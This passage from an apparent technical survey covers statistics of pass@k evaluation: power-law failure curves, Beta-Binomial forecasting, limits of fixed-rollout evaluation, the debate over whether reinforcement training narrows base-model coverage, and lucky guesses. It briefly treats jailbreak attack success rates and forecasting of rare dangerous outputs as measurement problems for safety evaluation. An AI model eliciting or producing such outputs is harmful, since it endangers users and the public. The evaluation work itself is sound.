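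The Beta distribution makes this exact. Its density is p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), divided by a constant B(α, β) that makes the total probability 1. To get the average failure rate after k attempts, multiply the density by (1 − p)^k and integrate over p from 0 to 1. The extra factor only raises the exponent of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + k − 1, so the integral is another constant of the same kind:

average failure after k attempts = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

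Writing B(α, β) as Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β), where Γ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial, turns this into

[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + k) / Γ(α + β + k)]

For large k the second bracket is close to k^(−α). The average failure rate is therefore a constant times k^(−α), and β affects only the constant.

The next table compares two hypothetical benchmarks, each with an average success rate of 10%. In one, every task has p = 0.1, while in the other, p follows the Beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 4.5.

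| Share of tasks unsolved after | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| every task has p = 0.1 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| p follows Beta(0.5, 4.5) | 90% | 55% | 20% | 6.5% | 2.1% |

In the Beta benchmark, 7.4% of tasks have a success probability per attempt below 0.001 and 2.3% have one below 0.0001, close to the shares unsolved after 1,000 and 10,000 attempts.

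Here α is the tail exponent, which describes how quickly tasks become rarer as p approaches 0. For small x, the share of tasks with p below x is proportional to x^α. Halving the number of unsolved tasks takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is twice as many if α is 1, four times if it is 0.5 and sixteen times if it is 0.25.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the rule holds beyond the Beta distribution. If the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1), failure falls like k^(−b) for large k, and the converse also holds under mild conditions. When p has a minimum above zero, failure eventually falls exponentially. In earlier experiments on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it is trained to refuse, the attacks' failure rate followed a power law for most of the models tested but fell faster for Llama 3 8B. The result explains this exception, because the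 attacks on Llama 3 8B had succeeded on every request within the budget, so there was no tail of very hard requests.

For the same reason, a power law on a real benchmark can hold only up to some k. A set of 128 problems has a smallest nonzero p. Once k is far larger than the inverse of that p, the curve must fall exponentially or, if some problems are impossible, level off at their share of the benchmark.

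It is less clear why benchmarks have such tails. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that designers deliberately include problems of widely varying difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results with a striking pattern. If they are right, a power law on one benchmark is weak evidence that another benchmark will show one.

### Fitting the success rates instead of the curve

The simplest forecast draws a straight line through the measured points on logarithmic axes and extends it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, find four faults with this:

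- The points aren't independent. All the estimates for different k come from the same attempts, and on a single task with both successes and failures, the estimate for one k fixes the estimates for all the others.
- The points aren't equally reliable. For a task with p = 0.01 and 100 attempts, the estimate of pass@1 has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and the estimate of pass@100 one of 48 points.
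- Some datasets don't follow a power law.
- Where a power law does hold, it holds only for large k, and a small evaluation may never get there.

The last fault can be severe. Suppose the failure rate is 0.9/k + 0.01/k^0.1. Up to k = 10, the first term accounts for nearly all of it, and a straight line on log-log axes through the values at k = 1 and k = 10 predicts 0.11% failure at k = 1,000. The true figure is 0.59%, because the second term falls more slowly and by then makes up most of the failure rate.

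Schaeffer and colleagues had already proposed fitting a distribution to the success rates and calculating the curve from it. On simulated data with a known exponent, their method had about a tenth of the relative error of a straight-line fit. But it sorted the observed success rates into bins. Kazdan and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, found that the binning put too much weight on very hard tasks, so the method consistently underestimated pass@k at large k.

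Their replacement fits a Beta distribution to the raw counts, as the empirical Bayes method for pooling tasks does. The number of successes s in b attempts at a task then follows a Beta-Binomial distribution:

P(s successes in b attempts) = C(b, s) × B(s + α, b − s + β) / B(α, β)

The method fits a beta distribution to the tasks' success rates, using the α and β that make the observed counts on all tasks most probable. It then predicts pass@k as 1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β). A task with no successes needs no special treatment, and the number of attempts run, b, can differ from task to task.

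They use that freedom to spend more attempts on hard tasks. Whether p is 0.25 or 0.75, pass@1,000 is almost exactly 1, so more attempts at such a task would barely improve the estimate. Each new attempt goes to the task with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the task with the fewest attempts. For a simpler estimator, they derive that when every p is known, the best number of attempts for each task is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)). This is largest at p = 1/(2k), or 0.0005 for k = 1,000.

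The main comparison used 10,000 attempts in total, or between 50 and 100 per problem, to predict pass@k for k up to 1,000 on mathematics, contest programming and jailbreaking. The true values came from 10,000 attempts per problem. The proposed method's predictions were the closest across the models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

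The straight-line method did especially badly, often predicting pass rates above 100%. This may be partly due to the version they tested. As they write it, the line relates the logarithm of pass@k to the logarithm of k, so pass@k grows as a power of k and can exceed 100%, unlike the curve that Brown and colleagues fitted.

One simulated test had 64 tasks, only 256 attempts in total and k = 1,000:

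| Method | Typical error, equal attempts per task | Typical error, extra attempts on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Binned Beta fit | 17 points | 5 points |
| Beta-Binomial fit | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |

The errors are square roots of the paper's mean squared errors, in percentage points of pass@k. The success rates in this test followed a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which is a Beta distribution with α = β = 1, so the fitted model was exactly right. On the real data, Kazdan and colleagues couldn't separate the benefit of the extra sampling from that of the better fit.

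They acknowledge that real tasks may not follow a Beta distribution. Even with unlimited attempts, the method converges on the best-fitting Beta distribution's prediction, which may differ from the true pass@k. They also note that AI companies need forecasts for values of k several orders of magnitude larger than theirs, and that 10,000 attempts per problem are too few to measure success rates below about 0.0001.

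### What n attempts per task leave open

Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that adding tasks does not, in general, remove the need for these assumptions, even though a million tasks with 16 attempts each would show the distribution of results in great detail.

Two hypothetical benchmarks show why three attempts per task may not be enough to predict success at 100. In one, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the other, half the tasks have a success rate of 0.211 and half have 0.789. After three attempts per task, a quarter of the tasks on each benchmark will have no successes, a quarter one, a quarter two and a quarter three. Evaluators can't distinguish the benchmarks from these results, no matter how many tasks they add. But after 100 attempts per task, about 1% of tasks remain unsolved on the first benchmark and about 1 in 40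 billion on the second. The unsolved share follows a power law only on the first, so evaluators can't determine the tail exponent from three attempts per task either. Singh and Singh construct a similar pair for 64 attempts per task.

Success counts from n attempts per task can determine only the first n moments of the distribution, which are the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ over the tasks. This is because the probability of each count is a polynomial in p of degree n. The failure rate after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which depends on the first k moments. For k = 2, it is 1 minus twice the average of p plus the average of p². When k is greater than n, the failure rate also depends on later moments, which the first n constrain only loosely.

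The theorem has an exception when the average of p² equals the square of the average of p. Every task must then have the same p, so two attempts per task are enough to determine pass@k for every k. The theorem also assumes that tasks are drawn at random from a population. Singh and Singh grant that it doesn't formally apply to a fixed list of tasks with results recorded separately for each one, though each p would still have to be estimated from n attempts.

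To see how much this matters in practice, they went back to the public data of Brown and colleagues. They treated the success rates observed in 10,000 attempts as the true ones and calculated the expected results of an evaluation with n attempts per task and unlimited tasks of this kind. Then they calculated the lowest and highest failure rates at k = 1,000 consistent with those results.

| Problems and model | Failure at k = 1,000 | Range from n = 16 | Range from n = 64 |
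|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts per task, the highest possible failure rate is between 1.5 and about 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts, the two are nearly equal. These ranges assume an unlimited number of tasks, and therefore no sampling error. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, nearly all the remaining failure comes from one problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000. An evaluator with a hundred or so tasks could not estimate the failure rate this precisely.

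Singh and Singh also give a simple bound that does allow for sampling error. Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen task has no success in n attempts. For any k above n, the average failure rate over k attempts lies between q^(k/n) and q. It can't exceed q because extra attempts never undo a success, and it would equal q if every unsolved task were impossible. It equals q^(k/n) when all tasks are equally hard. Since q is unknown, they calculate the lower limit from the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for q, and the upper limit from the upper end.

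For Llama-3-8B on MATH, the share of tasks with no successes, q, is 33% at n = 16. At k = 32, between 11% and 33% of tasks must therefore remain unsolved, which is a useful range. At k = 1,000 the limits are about 10^(−30) and 33%, and in simulated evaluations with a realistic number of tasks the typical interval ran from 10^(−38) to 42%. The bound is wide partly because it uses only q and ignores the success counts on the other tasks.

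Singh and Singh accept that a power law or a Beta-Binomial fit can be scientifically useful, particularly if it correctly predicts held-out results at a larger budget. But they object to treating the fitted tail as if it had been observed. They recommend publishing a forecast together with the range of values that the same results would allow without the assumed distribution. This range is still needed after extra attempts at hard tasks, because the forecast depends on that assumption.

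They also tested the Beta-Binomial fit, using 64 attempts per task. They added half a success and half a failure to each task's 10,000 results so that no success rate was exactly zero. This adjustment matters on CodeContests, where 87 of the 140 problems had no success and it lowers the failure rate at k = 1,000 from 71% to 68%. The forecast failure rates were somewhat high on three of the four sets: 8.7% compared with a reference value of 6.6% for the smaller model on MATH, 4.3% compared with 3.0% for the larger one, and 72% compared with 68% on CodeContests. On GSM8K the forecast was 0.001%, while the reference value was 0.21%, about 200 times as high, because a smooth curve fitted to more than a hundred easy problems did not account for one very hard problem.

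This is compatible with the small errors that Kazdan and colleagues report. They measure the error in pass@k, and on GSM8K a forecast of 99.999% instead of 99.79% is off by a fifth of a percentage point. That difference is negligible when estimating how many problems the model will solve, but it matters a great deal when estimating how often something will keep failing, such as an attack that almost never succeeds.

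### Rare behaviour across many queries

A company that releases a model faces a related problem. Its users send millions of different queries rather than repeating one query a million times, and the company wants to know whether any of them will produce a behaviour that never appeared in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from the AI company Anthropic, presents a method for forecasting this.

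Each query has an "elicitation probability", the chance that one output shows an unwanted behaviour. This is the single-attempt success rate p, with the unwanted behaviour counted as success. Low probabilities add up over different queries as they do over repeated attempts at one task. If a million queries each have p = 0.000001 and each gets one output, together they have a 63% chance of producing the behaviour at least once.

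Jones and colleagues found that −log(p) for the riskiest query shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if p is 10^(−8) for the riskiest query in a hundred and 10^(−4) for the riskiest in a thousand, the pattern predicts 10^(−2) for the riskiest in ten thousand and 10^(−1) for the riskiest in a hundred thousand. The forecasting method fits a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set, on suitably transformed axes, and extends it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect such a line.

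The main experiments tested two Claude models and their base models on model-written queries seeking dangerous chemical or biological information. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to predict the highest p among 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates here because they make a model look safer than it is.

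In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular harmful text from the model's token probabilities, instead of estimating p by sampling. This takes a single pass through the model and can measure values far too small for sampling to find. The limit that Singh and Singh describe doesn't apply to probabilities measured this way, because it comes from having only n yes-or-no results per task. However, the method covers only one fixed text, and a model could give the same information in many other ways. In a smaller test that did use repeated sampling, and identified harmful answers by a keyword, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the highest p would exceed 0.5.

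Extending the forecast to new queries still requires an assumption about a tail. It rests on ten data points, and Jones and colleagues warn that the result depends on which queries are in the test set. They checked it only up to deployments about a thousand times the size of the evaluation, whereas real deployments involve billions of queries. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. Real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, and a forecast based on earlier queries doesn't cover the new ones.

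## Base models that overtake their reinforcement-trained versions at large k

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that it can also reduce the number of problems the model solves when it gets hundreds of attempts at each. Their trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. Researchers have since argued about what this crossover shows. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) uses "sharpening" for training that raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k flat or lower at large k, and "expansion" for training that raises both.

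### The models and the curves

Most of the trained models were public releases, which Yue and colleagues compared with the models that the developers had started from.

| Task | Starting models | Trained versions | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | SimpleRLZoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
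| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | a version trained with the EasyR1 software | MathVista, MathVision |

The training mostly used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem, then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely.

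Yue and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 with a nucleus cut-off of 0.95. Each attempt could run to 16,384 tokens, or about twice that for DeepCoder and its starting model. In mathematics, they made 128 attempts per problem on most of the larger sets and 1,024 on the two small competition sets, AIME and AMC. Evaluators usually put worked examples in a base model's prompt, but Yue and colleagues left them out so that both models would get the same prompt. Without examples, the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text, which probably explains part of the gap at k = 1.

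On the Minerva mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its reinforcement-trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the reinforcement-trained model led by nearly 30 points at small k but fell behind as k increased. The curves for code and image problems were similar.

Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Training raises that chance to 90% on one problem and lowers it to 0.1% on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 92% to 61%. The base model overtakes the trained model at k = 77.

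Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH dataset and kept 821 others for testing. The table shows results from one GRPO run.

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | Held-out problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
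| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On the held-out problems, pass@1 nearly tripled while pass@256 fell by about five points. But the crossover is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. After 150 steps, the trained model was still a point ahead of the base model on MATH500 at k = 256. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms in this set-up, all six trained models beat the base model on MATH500 at k = 256, by 0.2 to 1.2 points, and three of the six beat it on the held-out problems. (Whether gaps this small are more than chance is a separate statistical question.)

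They also defined a "sampling efficiency gap" as the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. The gap was more than 40 points for all six algorithms. If the base model's pass@256 is the score training could reach by making existing solutions more likely, these algorithms reached less than half of it.

### Whether the base model already had the solutions

Yue and colleagues compared the lists of problems each model solved, because average curves can't show whether the two models solve the same ones. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On about 50 consecutive LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

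Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of count for a range of models and benchmarks in *The Invisible Leash*. After training, some problems gained a first verified success, but more lost all of theirs.

Yue and colleagues then tested whether the base model could have generated the trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Perplexity is 1 if the model gives every token a probability of 1, and 2 if it gives every token a probability of one half. For two AIME problems, they sampled 16 responses from each model and calculated the base model's perplexity on all of them. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so the base model gave them a higher average log-probability per token than it gave many of its own.

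This is weak evidence that all the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the base model, because it covers only two problems and an average over tokens can hide a rare step. If one token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of one in a million instead of being certain, perplexity rises by only about 1.4%, but the base model becomes a million times less likely to write that solution. Low perplexity therefore shows that the text is mostly the sort of thing the base model writes, but not that the base model would find the decisive step in any realistic number of attempts. The lists of solved problems are better evidence, because the base model produced those answers. Yue and colleagues also read some of the written reasoning behind correct answers to problems that were rarely solved, and most of those problems had at least one sound solution.

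Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, can raise pass@k even at large k. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, had clearly higher pass@k than the base model at both small and large k. Yue and colleagues concluded that the stronger model introduces reasoning patterns that RLVR does not.

### From solved problems to ability

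The argument against new abilities can be set out in four steps:

1. A problem is within a model's scope if at least one of k attempts solves it.
2. At k in the hundreds, the base model solves more problems than the trained model, including nearly all of those the trained model solves.
3. So the trained model's scope contains almost nothing that was outside the base model's.
4. So training added no new reasoning ability.

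Step 2 is a measurement, and step 3 follows from it and the definition in step 1. Step 4 follows only if a model's reasoning ability is the same thing as its scope. If ability is defined by pass@1 instead, the same run supports the opposite conclusion. Over 450 training steps, the model's chance of solving a held-out problem in one attempt rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while its pass@256 fell slightly.

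At k = 256, some large changes in p also barely affect the score. If training raises p on a problem from 0.02 to 0.9, pass@256 rises by less than one point, because it was already 99.4%. If training lowers p from 0.02 to 0.002, pass@256 falls by 59 points. Someone who asks only once would benefit greatly from the increase and hardly notice the decrease.

Yue and colleagues wanted to know whether RLVR discovers new strategies, as reinforcement learning had done in Go. Large k is a better test of this than pass@1, which may rise only because the model repeats old successes more often. But the term "reasoning ability" is a problem, because most readers will take it to include how often the reasoning works.

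The definition also needs a limit on k, since with unlimited attempts even the random typist would find every solution that fits in its output. No training, including distillation, could then add to the problems a base model can solve. The contrast between RLVR and distillation exists only when k is finite, so the claim has to be that current RLVR adds few or no problems to those the base model solves in a stated number of attempts, such as 256 or 1,024.

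Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods. They left open whether much more training would eventually let a model surpass its base model. The papers that report expansion beyond the base model mostly change the training, the tasks or the starting model.

### Longer training

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports the criticism that researchers often stop reinforcement learning after a few hundred steps, before a model has had time to discover anything. The run in the table above lasted 450 steps, and its pass@256 was falling, which gives no sign that longer training would have helped. But each step used 128 prompts, so the run went through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times. The decline may have come from repeating a small set of problems rather than from the length of training.

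The best-known claim for long training comes from ProRL, a 2025 paper on prolonged reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* cites it for the finding that longer, carefully controlled training can expand what a model can solve. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a separate NVIDIA report whose contributors include ProRL's authors, describes this kind of training in detail. The team trained a distilled model of 1.5 billion parameters on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, which the team replaced with a recent version of the model when progress stalled.

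In ProRL, long training kept improving pass@1, with average gains of 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in code and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains don't show what happens at large k, since in the run by Yue and colleagues pass@1 also kept rising while pass@256 fell. Some of ProRL's gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model used the wrong markup for its answers and failed even simple arithmetic tasks. On harder kinds of puzzle, Liu and colleagues report that the trained model often made no meaningful progress. Four researchers worked on both ProRL and *The Invisible Leash*, so studying long training doesn't place someone on one side of the dispute.

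In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a much bigger base model, with a trillion parameters, of which 63 billion are active at a time. They did not first show it worked solutions written by people. Early in training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 continued to climb. After 3,600 steps, the model solved 89% of AIME 2024 on a single attempt. A version with 104 billion parameters reached only 72% after 5,200 steps.

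Tang and colleagues conclude that training has a "discovery" phase followed by a "sharpening" phase. Their result is an exception to the pattern in smaller models, because pass@1024 rose under reinforcement learning alone. However, the base model rarely wrote step-by-step solutions, and the training gradually raised the length limit from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Some of the discovery may have been learning to write long solutions, which would make many problems easier. Tang and colleagues describe the new abilities as "dormant" ones that training unlocked, and they still call the knowledge gained in pretraining a rigid upper bound.

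### Less familiar tasks

Nearly all the early evidence came from mathematics and code, which are common in pretraining data. Cheng and colleagues built Guru, a set of 92,000 training problems that also covers science, logic, program simulation and questions about tables. They took 3,000 problems from each of the six domains and trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on one domain at a time. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved even when the training problems came from another domain. Performance in logic, simulation and tables improved meaningfully only when the model trained on problems from the same domain.

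Cheng and colleagues infer that training mostly brings out existing knowledge in the familiar domains but probably teaches new skills in the others. This inference is indirect, because practice on logic puzzles, for example, could also improve results by making a rare but existing method more reliable. Their pass@k results are more direct evidence. On Zebra puzzles, where the solver fills in a grid from clues about positions and matching properties, both final Guru models solved more problems at large k than their base models. Elsewhere, the result varied with the task, model size and sampling settings. The Zebra result contradicts the view that RLVR can never expand a model's scope, but it comes from an artificial puzzle that the base models had probably seen little of.

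### A few solutions from a teacher

The curriculum paper of June 2026 adds a small amount of outside help, so that training can also make use of problems on which every sampled answer would otherwise be wrong. Each round of its method has three stages:

1. Make 256 attempts at each training problem, with three different seeds, and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success took.
2. Pick ten problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it doesn't solve within 256. Fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to these twenty.
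3. Run ordinary GRPO on problems chosen to include both hard cases and enough cases that the model sometimes solves.

Each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters went through three rounds and was then tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. The table gives pass@256 averaged over the three tests.

| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
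| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 problems that the starting models had failed to solve in 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. In total, 350 problems remained unsolved after training, so about 38 of them must have been problems that the starting models had solved.

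These figures need some caution. The counts of unsolved problems don't match the paper's pass@256 scores, which imply 53 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, not the 86 reported. The starting scores also look low. The paper gives Qwen2.5-7B a pass@1 of 17.7% on MATH500, about half the 34.5% that Yue and colleagues measured. If the prompt or the output limit lowered those scores, some of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the required form.

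Even at face value, the result doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, because the method includes a little distillation, which they had already found to expand a model's scope. The result suggests that very few teacher solutions may be enough to expand it. The column for ordinary RLVR is harder to reconcile with any general rule, because it shows a gain of 14 points for Qwen3-8B and a loss of 15 for Llama, with no teacher in either case.

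### Starting before pretraining is finished

Bansal and colleagues suspected that sharpening comes from the fine-tuning on worked solutions that developers usually do before reinforcement learning. To separate the two stages, the team pretrained a model with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, saved copies during pretraining and then trained each copy in several ways.

Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a model pretrained on only 4 billion tokens. Its pass@1 on grade-school word problems rose from about 2% to about 18%, and its pass@32 also rose substantially. When they first fine-tuned a copy of the model on worked solutions, pass@32 rose during fine-tuning and then fell slightly during reinforcement learning, while pass@1 continued to improve. They suggest that a model that has already seen solutions to the same questions has less left to discover.

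Some reinforcement learning runs that started from very early copies of the model failed to improve, and the reported gains come only from the runs that worked. Direct reinforcement learning was also less effective on harder competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning on these problems, while a model four times as large started higher but gained no more. Fine-tuning on about 23 different solutions per problem gave better pass@8 and pass@32 than reinforcement learning did, which fits the finding that learning from good teacher models widens coverage.

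The comparison also stops at k = 32. Many of the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found occurred at larger k, so a reinforcement-trained model could beat its base model at k = 32 and still fall behind it at k = 256. Earlier fine-tuning cannot fully explain sharpening either, because the crossover still appeared in their mathematics experiments, which started from pretrained models with no separate fine-tuning stage.

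### Where the disagreement now stands

Both sides accept that RLVR raises pass@1, and that ordinary RLVR often adds little at large k for models already well prepared in mathematics or code. The curriculum paper starts from this limited gain at large k, and Tang and colleagues also observe it later in their own training. Both sides also accept that solutions from a stronger model can help a model solve additional problems, and few would now deny that reinforcement learning alone sometimes raises pass@k at fairly large k.

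The remaining dispute is partly about the word "new". Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem in one sample from 0.00001 to 0.01. Pass@1024 then rises from 1% to almost 100%, which counts as expansion under Yue and colleagues' definition. Someone who believes every ability comes from pretraining can still say that the base model could already produce the solution and that training made it a thousand times more likely. More sampling can't settle this, because both descriptions are consistent with the same two rates.

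Reinforcement training seems more likely to raise pass@k at large k on tasks that were rare in pretraining, such as the Zebra puzzles, and in models that have not yet learned to write out solutions, such as the early checkpoints and the trillion-parameter base model. In both cases, the base model's success rates are low for reasons that practice can fix. The effect of longer training is less clear. Pass@256 fell steadily in one small run, while pass@1024 rose and then stayed level in a very large one, but the runs also differed in model size, training data and length limit, so the contrast can't be attributed to the number of steps. The starting model also matters, but nobody has a reliable way to predict how. Bansal and colleagues found that copies with a higher pass@k before training generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, so the initial score predicts the final one but not whether training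 will improve it.

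## Right answers reached by guessing or by faulty reasoning

The crossover between base and trained models means less if the base model's extra successes are lucky guesses. Grading with an answer key covers only the final answer, so a correct guess counts as much as a sound solution. This hardly matters with one attempt per problem, but the chance of at least one lucky guess grows with every further attempt.

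AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random has a pass@1 of 0.1%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, its chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.999^1,024, or about 64%, so it would solve about 19 of 30 problems on average. On AIME 2024, the trained model of Yue and colleagues also solved 19, and its base model solved only four more. These totals alone can't show whether either model was guessing.

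Guessing could even produce a crossover by itself. Suppose neither model can solve a problem that has a thousand possible answers. The base model guesses evenly among them, while the trained model gives the same wrong answer every time. The base model's pass@1,024 is then 64% and the trained model's is zero. Since reinforcement learning tends to make outputs less varied, some such effect is likely.

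### How easy it is to guess

Guessing common answers works better than guessing at random. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) tested a baseline that lists the most frequent answers in the training set first, regardless of the question. On mathematical and factual questions, this baseline solved more problems than repeated sampling from some language models. The mathematical questions came from MATH, where Brown and colleagues saw coverage rise steeply even for a very small model, so common answers may explain some of that rise.

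The number of possible answers can also be very small. *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) used a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the starting model solved every problem in the set.

Programs are much harder to guess than numerical answers. If a program must return the right number between 0 and 999 on each of eight tests, random outputs will pass all eight about once in 10^24 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore treat pass@k as reliable for code. But if the function only answers yes or no, random outputs will pass eight tests once in 256 attempts. Unit tests can also accept wrong programs for other reasons, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* points out that drawing more samples doesn't make such errors less likely. Still, the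 crossover also appeared in code, so guessed numbers can't fully explain it.

### Reading the rare successes by hand

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues took problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, read every solution with a correct answer, and counted the problems that had at least one sound chain of reasoning.

On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that were easy to guess. They had the base model answer each problem many times without any reasoning, and dropped the problems it occasionally got right, in under about 5% of attempts. They kept the problems it often got right, because they thought these were probably just easy. This left 18 of the 30 problems, and the pass@k curves on those 18 looked much like the originals.

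The intervals in the table are exact 95% binomial intervals for the share of similar problems that would have a sound solution.

| Problems | Model | Rarely solved problems | With a sound solution | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | base | 25 | 24 | 80% to 99.9% |
| GSM8K | trained | 25 | 23 | 74% to 99% |
| AIME 2024 | base | 6 | 5 | 36% to 99.6% |
| AIME 2024 | trained | 6 | 4 | 22% to 96% |
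| Mathematics with images | each of the two | 8 | 7 | 47% to 99.7% |

(The AIME count for the base model leaves out a seventh problem, where the solution skipped steps and the readers couldn't decide.)

The GSM8K result is fairly strong evidence that most rare successes on grade-school problems are genuine. The AIME result is much weaker evidence. It shows that the base model sometimes reasons its way to a rare success, but not whether it does so on most such problems or only a minority. The samples are also far too small to compare the two models, though nothing in them suggests that guessing helped the base model more than the trained one.

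It isn't always obvious whether a solution's reasoning is sound. Yue and colleagues print a base model's solution to an AIME problem that asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the items it lists. The model sets up the right equation but writes 1,924 for a sum that should be 2,024, and 805 for one that should be 905. The two errors cancel, and the model gets the correct answer, 73. Yue and colleagues class the solution as correct, but a reader who requires every line to be true would reject it.

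### Requiring correct reasoning as well

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. It uses the standard pass@k estimator, with c as the number of attempts that pass both checks.

There are hundreds of thousands of solutions, too many to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues use an 8-billion-parameter language model to grade them. They prompt it to go through each solution step by step, list any missing steps and any errors in calculation, logic or concepts, and finish with a yes or a no. The model grades each solution three times, and they report results for three rules, which require one, two or all three verdicts to be yes.

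Under ordinary pass@k, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with and sometimes overtook DAPO-Qwen-32B, its reinforcement-trained version, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The difference was much smaller on two easier sets, where the base model soon found sound solutions too. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

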